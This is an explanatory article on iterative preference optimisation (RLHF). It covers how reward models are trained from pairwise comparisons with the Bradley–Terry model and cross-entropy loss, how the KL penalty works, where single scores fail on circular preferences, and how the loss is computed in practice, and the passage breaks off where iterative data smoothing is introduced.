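# Iterative preference optimisation: training a second model to predict which responses users prefer

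## What is the second model, and what does one round of training look like?

Iterative preference optimisation improves a language model using people's choices between its responses. Developers first train the language model to continue text, and then usually to answer questions by imitating written examples. Preference optimisation comes next. People compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict which response a person will choose. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the second model. They can repeat these steps with the improved model's new responses. Most researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

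### Why people compare responses

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests one quick practice run and advises settling on the one or two points that matter most. A person reads both and picks one, say the warmer reply. This choice is recorded as a preference label, without a reason or any corrected text.

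Developers also train the language model to imitate ideal responses written by people, in an earlier stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the limits of using imitation alone. The imitation loss does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it trains the model to copy every example, including the poor ones. In the paper's tests on Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of this advantage came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. For models of 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of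 the gap between the two kinds of training.

A simpler reason is that people can often recognise a good response that they could not have written. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert treats this as the starting point for collecting preference data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also relied on it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they used about 900 comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, without anyone having to demonstrate a backflip in the robot's body.

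By Lambert's account, almost everyone trains the second model on comparisons between pairs of responses and keeps ratings only as supplementary data. Ratings seem to carry more information than comparisons if people give them consistently. But in early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Christiano and colleagues tested exact scores, taken from the true reward of each task. In simulated robotics, training the second model on comparisons still worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. In Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on human inconsistency than on any general advantage over ratings.

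Comparisons are noisy too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Because trained labellers often choose differently, a useful prediction of their choice has to be a probability.

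### The two models and the objective

The language model being improved is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is a whole response y to a prompt x, and a policy with parameters θ gives it the probability π_θ(y | x). The policy writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

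The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a single response and returns one number, the score r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for its parameters. Some of the original papers instead use θ for the reward model's parameters and φ for the policy's. Developers usually build the reward model by taking a language model and replacing its final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with a small layer that produces a single number. The reward model doesn't have to be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable in training.

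A score for one response is not yet a prediction about a choice between two. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, supplies the link. It gives each response a positive strength and takes the chance that a judge picks a response to be its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is e raised to the power of the score, that chance depends only on the score gap, the first score minus the second:

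P_φ(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r_φ(x, y₁) − r_φ(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between two scores gives a predicted probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. A score of 3 means nothing by itself, because adding the same amount to every score does not change any prediction.

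The reward model scores the policy's responses during training because there are more of them than people have time to judge. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, people supplied about 60,000 labels, while the policy produced 2 million responses, each of which needed a score.

With scores available for any response, the aim of training fits on one line. Developers look for the θ that maximises expected score minus penalty:

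E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

The expectation E is an average over prompts from a training pool and the policy's own responses to them. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, discourages the policy from differing from a reference model π_ref, which is an earlier copy of the policy, typically the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and β sets how heavily it is weighted. If a response has become eight times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1, so with β at 0.1 the training program deducts about 0.2 from the response's score.

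According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those used to train the reward model, where the model's scores are more reliable. If the policy strays too far, its predicted score can keep rising while people's actual preference for its responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. In one set of experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only the style of a passage and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

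### One round in order

At the start of a round, developers draw prompts from a pool and have the current policy write several responses to each one. The responses differ because the policy picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Comparisons between responses from the current policy are called on-policy data. Many projects also use responses from other sources. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, also showed their labellers summaries from the initial policy, several baselines and the people who wrote the posts.

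Next, labellers compare the responses. Reading a long prompt takes time however many responses follow it, so showing more than two at once is more efficient. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine, and a full ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. In some projects, another language model makes the choices instead of a person.

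Developers then fit the reward model to the labels. For each pair, the training program computes two scores, converts the gap between them into a predicted probability for the response the labeller chose, and computes a loss that rises as this probability falls. Suppose the labeller chose the warm reply to the panicking presenter, but the reward model gives it a score of 0.2 and the blunt reply 0.7. The gap of −0.5 converts to a 38% probability for the warm reply. A gradient step, a small adjustment of φ that reduces the loss on a batch of pairs, tends to raise the warm reply's score relative to the blunt one's. Because the same parameters produce every score, the step also shifts the scores of other replies with similar features, so the reward model can score responses that nobody has labelled.

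Updating the policy requires no labellers. The policy generates responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes θ to raise the objective. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any human labels for this step. The updated policy then supplies the responses for the next round.

Real projects have followed this loop only loosely. Stiennon and colleagues describe it as repeatable but say that they did not follow it precisely, and that they changed their data collection and training as labels accumulated. Ouyang and colleagues write that the labelling and policy steps can alternate continuously, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies already trained against a reward model. Their model, InstructGPT, is the standard illustration of the method, but it is therefore weak evidence that repeating rounds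 helps.

### How the scores change the policy

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares each response's score, less the penalty, with an estimate of what the policy would normally get on that prompt. It raises the probability of the response's tokens if the result is better than the estimate and lowers it if the result is worse. The reward model scores only the complete response, so the algorithm needs many samples to identify which tokens made the difference. The three OpenAI papers on language models from 2019 to 2022 all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far one update can move the probabilities. Keeping the best of N samples is simpler. Developers sample, for instance, four responses to a prompt, score them all and fine-tune the policy to imitate the top scorer as if a person had written it. Lambert calls this rejection sampling. He reserves "best-of-N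 sampling" for a system that picks the top-scoring response when a user asks a question and leaves θ unchanged. Papers often report best-of-N sampling as a baseline, and a good result shows that the reward model can select well, since the policy has not changed.

### Two senses of "iterative"

"Iterative" can describe either the fitting of the reward model or the procedure as a whole. Fitting is iterative, like almost all machine learning, because the training program takes many gradient steps, each on a small batch, until the model's predictions match the labels reasonably well. The whole procedure is iterative when developers run several rounds, each with new responses and new labels.

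In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model before the policy's training began and refitted it 19 more times as labels came in. Each refit started again from the original language model with a new final layer and made one pass through all the labels collected. At their batch size of 32, a pass through 60,000 labels takes roughly 1,900 gradient steps. More steps on the same labels would have fitted the reward model more closely to choices people had already made, but only a new round could add choices about the responses the policy had since begun to write.

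Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected labels and fitted the reward model at the same time, rather than in separate rounds. Each process passed its output to the next, so new comparisons arrived throughout training.

### Names that cause confusion

"Iterative preference optimisation" also has a narrower use, for repeated training by a direct method, which trains the policy on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023) uses the phrase in this sense in its subtitle. In that paper, Xu, Lee and colleagues train a policy directly on labelled pairs, then have it write four responses to each of a set of new prompts. An existing reward model scores the four, the highest and the lowest become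 a new pair, and the policy trains again on old and new pairs together. They apply this method to their own loss and to DPO, and call the DPO version Iterative DPO. The second model in this loop is used only to label pairs, so it is not refitted between rounds and the policy never trains directly on its scores.

The abbreviation "IPO" can also mislead, because it usually stands for identity preference optimisation, a direct method with a different loss from DPO's, rather than iterative preference optimisation. Lambert notes that "RLHF" covers several overlapping approaches in everyday use, and he prefers "preference fine-tuning" as the general term for methods with and without a reward model.

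### Where the method came from

Researchers had been learning reward functions from human judgements for years before 2017, mostly in small settings. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, and needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training with 5,000 human comparisons on a style task, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation, where the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

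In response, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and supervised the labellers much more closely, and their labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. InstructGPT then extended the method from summaries to the broad mix of requests OpenAI's customers were sending. Labellers preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, it said it had used the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection.

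Preference training is now one of several stages. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training, with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers taking a growing share of the computation. Some recent recipes involve training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one, with fewer successive versions of a single model. The developers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those rounds retrain a reward model on new preference labels.

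## What probability is the second model trained to predict?

The reward model is trained to predict the true preference probability, P*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), which is the share of judgements, among the people asked, that favour response y₁ over response y₂ for prompt x. If 70 out of 100 people prefer the warm reply to the panicking presenter over the other reply, a well-fitted reward model would give the warm reply a 70% chance of being preferred. This probability is "true" only of the people asked, and a group with different tastes would have a different P*. A high P* does not mean that the warm reply is better advice.

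Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define this probability from comparison records alone. It is the fraction of times y₁ won among all the cases in a very large record where labellers compared these two responses to this prompt. This definition assumes nothing about how people choose, whereas the reward model assumes that each response can be given a single score and that every probability can be calculated from the gaps between scores.

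The target parameters, φ*, are the reward-model parameters with the lowest expected loss on a given distribution of comparisons. If some setting of the parameters makes the predicted probability equal P* on every pair, φ* is such a setting. If no setting does, φ* is a compromise that depends on which pairs are common in the data. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) average the loss over the current policy's own responses, so their φ* changes as the policy changes.

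### Why the loss is lowest at the true probability

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. Write p for P* and q for the predicted probability that y₁ wins. Labellers choose y₁ with probability p, which costs −ln q, and otherwise choose y₂, which costs −ln(1 − q). The expected loss is therefore

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

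Adding and subtracting the same expression with p inside the logarithms splits it into two parts:

L(q) = [ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ] + [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The first bracket is the entropy of the labels, which measures how evenly people divide. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second bracket is the KL divergence between P* and the prediction. The policy's penalty uses the same measure, but here there are only two possible outcomes. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the expected loss is lowest when the prediction matches P*.

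Pukdee and colleagues prove the version of this result for a whole dataset, where the expected loss is a constant plus a weighted average of the divergences. Each pair's weight is how often labellers compare it. A pair they never compare has zero weight, so the loss does not directly constrain the prediction for it.

Counting correct guesses would not single out P* in this way. When P* is 0.7, a model that predicts 51% and one that predicts 99% both favour the majority's choice, so both match 70% of the labels. But their expected cross-entropy losses are 0.685 and 1.389.

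The entropy is also the lowest expected loss that any reward model can reach. It is zero when everyone agrees and 0.693 when people split evenly, so a loss of 0.6 may be excellent or poor depending on the data. InstructGPT's labellers, for instance, agreed about 73% of the time. If they chose independently and every pair of responses split them in the same proportion, P* would be about 84% for the favoured response. The lowest possible expected loss would then be about 0.44, and no reward model could be expected to match more than 84% of individual labels. Real pairs vary, so these figures are only a rough guide.

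### The gradient, and an example with P* at 0.7

The predicted probability is the logistic function of the score gap, Δ = r_φ(x, y₁) − r_φ(x, y₂). The slope of that function is q(1 − q), and differentiating the expected loss gives

dL/dΔ = −p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p

The chain rule extends this to the reward model's parameters:

∇_φ L = (q − p) · ∇_φ Δ

Here ∇_φ Δ is the rate at which the gap changes with each parameter. A gradient step moves φ against the loss gradient, so the gap tends to rise when the prediction is below P* and fall when it is above. The factor q − p also scales the step, so the expected steps shrink as the prediction approaches P*, even if the developers keep the learning rate fixed.

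For example, if P* is 0.7, the score gap is the only parameter and the step size is 1, then each step changes the gap by 0.7 minus the current prediction.

| Steps taken | Score gap | Predicted probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 55.0% | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 58.7% | 0.638 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 61.4% | 0.627 |
| 10 | 0.779 | 68.5% | 0.611 |
| Limit | 0.847 | 70.0% | 0.611 |

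The gap approaches ln(0.7/0.3), the value that the logistic function converts to 70%. Near this limit, each step removes about 21% of the remaining distance, because the slope of the logistic function there is 0.7 × 0.3. After ten steps, the loss is almost at its minimum, but the prediction is still 1.5 percentage points below 70%.

A training program uses individual labels, not the 70% itself. Each label moves the gap up by 1 − q or down by q. When the prediction is exactly right, at q = 0.7, 70% of labels move the gap up by 0.3 and 30% move it down by 0.7, and these moves cancel on average. Each move is still large, so developers need large batches or a falling step size to keep the model near its target.

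### When each pair has only one label

Preference datasets rarely contain a hundred judgements of the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical case, in which labellers compare a given response with one other response, once. The winner's recorded share of the judgements is then 1, whatever the value of P*.

With the target at 1, the derivative is q − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. In the same one-parameter example, the gap starts at 0, rises to 0.500, 0.878 and 1.171 over the first three steps, and reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and about 6.9 after 1,000. It keeps growing, but more and more slowly. After 1,000 steps, the reward model predicts the recorded choice with 99.9% confidence, and its training loss is far below 0.611, which would be the minimum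 if people really divided 70 to 30.

Using one set of parameters to produce all the scores can limit the gaps between them. Suppose the dataset contains thousands of pairs that differ mainly in warmth, and the warmer reply won 70% of them. A model that cannot otherwise tell these pairs apart has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the best prediction is a 70% chance that the warmer reply wins. A large network trained on the same labels many times may find enough incidental detail to fit each label separately. One remedy is to use soft labels, which set the target for a single choice somewhat below 1.

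Shared parameters also make estimation possible with so few comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of different language models. One arena had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is more than enough to estimate a separate score for each. Reward modelling often has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating N unrelated scores takes on the order of N ln N comparisons. The reward model can work with fewer because it predicts scores from features of the text, much as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its players before it has played a match.

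### Scores have no fixed zero

Adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on score gaps. Even unlimited data therefore could not determine this constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If the best reply to the presenter scores 3 and the best reply to a coding question scores 1, the comparison data are no evidence that the first reply is better.

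Adding a constant that depends only on the prompt shifts every policy's expected score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The constants do matter if someone wants to apply a single cut-off score across prompts. They also mean that φ* may not be unique, since several parameter settings can give identical predictions.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. In their experiments, which used existing reward models as simulated labellers, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, mostly when the responses to a single prompt were of similar quality. The experiments did not test whether people can compare replies to different questions as reliably as a simulated labeller does.

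### How quickly the estimate improves

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound on the error that remains after n comparisons. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response, that these features are known and do not change in training, and that features and weights stay within fixed limits. They also assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Only the weights, φ, need estimating. If φ̂ is the estimate that minimises the loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

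‖φ̂ − φ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

where C is a fixed constant. This is the simple form, for comparisons that cover every direction in which the weights can vary. Otherwise the bound has an extra term.

The matrix Σ summarises how the features differ within the compared pairs, and the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the score gap over those pairs. Since n is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The coverage of the comparisons matters as much as their number. If both responses in every labelled pair were in English, the data would carry no information about the weight on language, and the error could be small on the labelled pairs but large on a pair with one French and one English response.

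The remaining quantity, γ, is 1/(2 + e^S + e^(−S)), where S is the largest score the limits allow. It is 0.105 when S is 2 and 0.007 when S is 5, so the bound becomes very loose if scores can be large. This is because the size of a gap is hard to estimate from near-unanimous choices. Mistaking a P* of 70% for 69% changes the implied gap by 0.05, while mistaking 99% for 98% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that labellers should compare responses with fairly close scores. If only the order matters, though, well-separated pairs are easier to get right. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, spreading the true scores out evenly without changing their order made the learned order more accurate, especially when there were few comparisons.

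The assumption of fixed features is furthest from practice, since developers usually train the whole reward model, including the layers that produce the features. Sun and colleagues partly address this by proving that a multi-layer network on top of fixed features also converges to the true scores, up to a constant. Their proof still assumes that the true score varies smoothly with the features, that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, and that few comparisons have a P* near 0 or 1.

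Pukdee and colleagues looked for the effect of coverage in real data. They trained four copies of a simple reward model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset, and tested them all on general instruction-following comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82% right. The one trained on SHP, whose comparisons covered the test responses best by the paper's measure, got 78%, and those trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, got 74% and 75%. The results agree with the theory, but four datasets are too few to rule out other explanations, and another reward model supplied the test labels.

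An estimate that is accurate on average does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the top-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected true score, however many comparisons the developers collect. Lowering the scores of responses that the comparisons cover poorly fixes the problem in this case, and the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy close to its starting point, as InstructGPT's training did, serves a similar purpose.

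### Preferences that run in a circle

The bounds above take the Bradley–Terry model for granted. It can fail even when each person is perfectly consistent, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show with three people and three responses. Their example works for the presenter if the third reply is a checklist:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
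|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Checklist | Warm | Blunt |
| Person 2 | Blunt | Checklist | Warm |
| Person 3 | Warm | Blunt | Checklist |

Two of the three people prefer the warm reply to the blunt one, two prefer the blunt reply to the checklist, and two prefer the checklist to the warm reply, so P* is 2/3 for each of these preferences. A reward model that gives each reply a single score cannot predict all three, because it would have to score the warm reply above the blunt one, the blunt one above the checklist, and the checklist above the warm reply.

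If labellers see each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model can do no better than predict 50% for every pair. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. Here every response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so all three average 50% and receive equal scores. The expected loss stays at 0.693 even with more data or training, whereas a model that predicted the true probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 would reach 0.637.

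If labellers see some pairs more often than others, the fitted model can favour the reply that fewer people prefer. Suppose they compare the warm reply with each of the other two twice as often as they compare those two with each other. Minimising the loss then scores the checklist 0.17 above the warm reply and the warm reply 0.17 above the blunt one. The fitted model gives the checklist a 58% chance of beating the blunt reply, although only a third of people prefer it. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on which responses the developers sampled. The target parameters can therefore change between rounds even if nobody's preferences have.

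The assumption can also fail when preferences don't form a circle. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two score gaps of 0.847 add up, and the Bradley–Terry model must predict that 84.5% prefer A to C. The real figure could be 70% or 95%. Replacing the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, an older alternative that Sun and colleagues also discuss, would only change the prediction to 85.3%. The exact shape of the curve matters much less than the assumption that one number per response is enough.

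Pukdee and colleagues show that when the assumption is false, the fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model nearest to P* in average KL divergence. In their tests on simulated preferences, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 where they did not. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) argues that the distortion is most severe for plain win–loss records, the form most preference labels take. Its proposed model splits preferences into a consistent ranking and a circular remainder, so an analyst can estimate both.

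Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition that developers can check against their own procedure. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are produced independently. Pairing the output of a "good" generator with that of a separate "bad" one meets this condition. If someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one, the condition fails and the model may not fit.

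It is harder to establish how common circles are among real preferences. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have circular preferences. Most preference data would not reveal a circle, because labellers would have to compare each of three responses with the other two, which never happens if each response appears in only one comparison. When a single labeller ranks several responses, as InstructGPT's labellers did, the ranking cannot contain a circle, so only disagreement between labellers could produce one.

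### Comparing both responses at once

One way to address these failures is to stop giving each response a single score. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes the prompt and both responses as input and returns the probability that the first response wins. With cross-entropy loss and enough data and capacity, the model's best prediction for any pair in the data is P*, even when preferences are circular, and it does not depend on how often the pair appears. Developers could therefore keep the model from one round to the next and add new comparisons, although with limited data its accuracy would still depend on how well the data covers each kind of pair.

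Without a score for each response, the policy needs a different objective. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, known in game theory as a Nash equilibrium. For the circle of three replies, this policy gives each reply with probability one-third.

They contrast this with score maximisation in a similar case, where three types of people have conflicting preferences over three responses. One type makes up 30.3% of the population and the other two 34.8% each. A reward model scores one response slightly above the rest, and a policy that maximises the score without a KL penalty always gives that response. The equilibrium policy gives two of the responses 34.8% of the time each and the third 30.3%. If a slight shift in the proportions gives a different response the highest score, the score maximiser switches to it entirely, while the equilibrium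 policy hardly changes. Whether the mixture is preferable depends on the use, since each user still receives only one reply.

The experimental evidence in the paper is modest. On a summarisation task judged by a large language model, policies trained with six settings of the main new algorithm won between 28% and 60% of comparisons with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. Munos and colleagues do not claim that their approach is superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned models and the settings had not been tuned. Comparing responses in pairs also takes more computation. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 evaluations, while scoring the eight with a reward model takes eight.

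Other designs keep more of the original structure. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on the General Preference Model, which replaces the score gap with a function of both responses that changes sign when they swap places. A pair's two win probabilities still add up to one, but the probabilities for different pairs no longer have to fit a single ranking.

### Whether the right order is enough

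Sun and colleagues defend single scores on different grounds. If a system samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, not predict exact probabilities. The system makes the same choice whether the scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 500. The Bradley–Terry loss is then one of several ways to learn an order. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the score.

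The experiments compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, judging each reward model by the quality of the best response it picked out of 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels increased, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Because the labels came from existing reward models that give each response a single score, the experiments could not include circular preferences, where there is no correct order to learn.

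The argument is also weaker for a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but halves the weight of the penalty relative to the scores, so the policy will move further from the reference model. Stretching only the highest scores would change how the policy trades a chance of a high score against the risk of a low one, because training maximises the average score.

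Munos and colleagues show that a policy with a higher average score can lose a direct comparison even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. In their example, three responses have true scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and a constraint requires the policy to give the worst response twice as often as the best. A policy that gives the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one-third has an expected score of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 from always giving the middle response. In a direct comparison, however, people would prefer the middle response to that policy's output 50.5% of the time. The margin is tiny, but the reward model in this example has no error. The two measures give different rankings because the gain in expected score comes from a response that already wins most of its comparisons, and raising a score that is already high adds little to the chance of winning.

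## How is the loss computed in practice?

A reward model replaces a language model's output layer with a small layer called a scalar head. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The head multiplies each number in the final layer's hidden state by a weight and adds the results to get the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this design for models such as Llama and Mistral. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the head has about 4,096 weights. Almost everything the reward model can detect about a response must therefore come from the layers below the head.

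### From a response to a score

The training program feeds in the prompt followed by the whole response and applies the head to the hidden state of the last token. In these networks, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's is the only one that depends on the entire response.

In code, it is easy to read the score from the wrong position. The rows in a batch must have equal length, so the program pads the shorter ones, and the last position in a row may hold no text. Lambert's example code counts the real tokens in each row and reads the score at the last of them. He says most of the difficulty in implementing a reward model lies in preparing and loading the data, since the loss itself takes one line.

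Some other kinds of reward model apply a head throughout the response. According to Lambert, an outcome reward model estimates at every token how likely a solution is to end in a correct answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Both learn from correctness labels, so they don't need preference pairs, but someone has to be able to say what a correct answer or step is.

### Two pairs through the loss

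Suppose a batch contains two pairs of replies. In the first, a labeller chose the warm reply to the panicking presenter over the blunt one, and the reward model scores them 1.3 and 0.4. In the second, a user asked why a program crashes, and the labeller chose a short fix over a long explanation, but the reward model scores the fix 0.2 and the explanation 0.8.

| Prompt | Chosen score | Rejected score | Score gap | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
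|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.341 |
| Crashing program | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.354 | 1.037 |
| Mean | | | | | 0.689 |

The same network, with the same parameters, scores all four responses. Two separate networks could have different zero points, which would make the difference between their scores meaningless. For each pair, the program subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and takes the negative logarithm of the logistic function of the difference. It then averages the results over the batch. Here the mean is just below 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score, because the misranked pair about the crashing program raised the mean almost as much as the presentation pair lowered it.

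Calculating the probability first and then its logarithm can fail. At a gap of −100, the program would need e^100, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It would record infinity, round the probability to zero and then try to take the logarithm of zero. An equivalent form avoids this:

−ln σ(Δ) = max(−Δ, 0) + ln(1 + e^(−|Δ|))

The exponent is never positive, so the exponential cannot overflow. At a gap of −100, the loss is 100. Standard libraries provide a log-sigmoid function for this purpose, and Lambert's code uses it.

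The optimiser then changes the parameters. The mean loss falls by 0.145 per unit of gap for the presentation pair and 0.323 for the crashing program, at the current scores, because the correction grows with the error. If the training program could change the four scores directly, a step size of 1 would bring the gaps to 1.19 and 0.05 and the mean loss to 0.468. In practice, it can only change the scores through shared weights, so it works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affects each score. The changes to the weights are small. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 512 pairs in each batch.

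### Several responses to one prompt

If a labeller ranks nine responses, they form 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. InstructGPT's developers first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass because training used each response for up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging their losses. The program then scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs, instead of doing the 72 scorings needed to process the pairs separately. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons.

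The averaging also affects how much each prompt counts. A ranking of nine responses yields six times as many pairs as a ranking of four. Lambert points out that without the averaging, the longer ranking would therefore contribute more to the total loss.

Developers can also fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Lambert describes it in connection with the Starling models. It multiplies the probability that the top response beats all the others by the probability that the next one beats all that remain, and so on down the list. For responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the predicted probability of that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49%. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

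*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes another way to save computation. Some of Meta's labellers improved the response they had chosen by editing it, so the edited version ranked first, the original second and the rejected response third. The training program placed the prompt and all its responses in a single row, with the responses in random order, so it had to process the prompt only once. This only approximates scoring each response separately, because earlier responses in the row can affect the scores of later ones. In Meta's tests, the method made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

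### One pass through the data

Most developers train a reward model for a single pass, or epoch, over their comparisons. InstructGPT's developers found that several passes quickly increased the loss on comparisons held back from training, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, explain this with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, fully minimising the loss will raise C's score above A's without limit, and a policy trained hard on those scores will always give C.

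A single gradient step from equal scores avoids this mistake. Zhu and colleagues show that the step changes each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. A would have about 731 wins over B and 269 losses, so its score would rise by around 460 units, while C's would rise by one. Stopping early therefore limits how far a rarely compared response's score can move, but even the well-measured scores may be far from their true values.

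### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing as a way to train for longer without chasing accidental wins. It changes the labels as well as the model:

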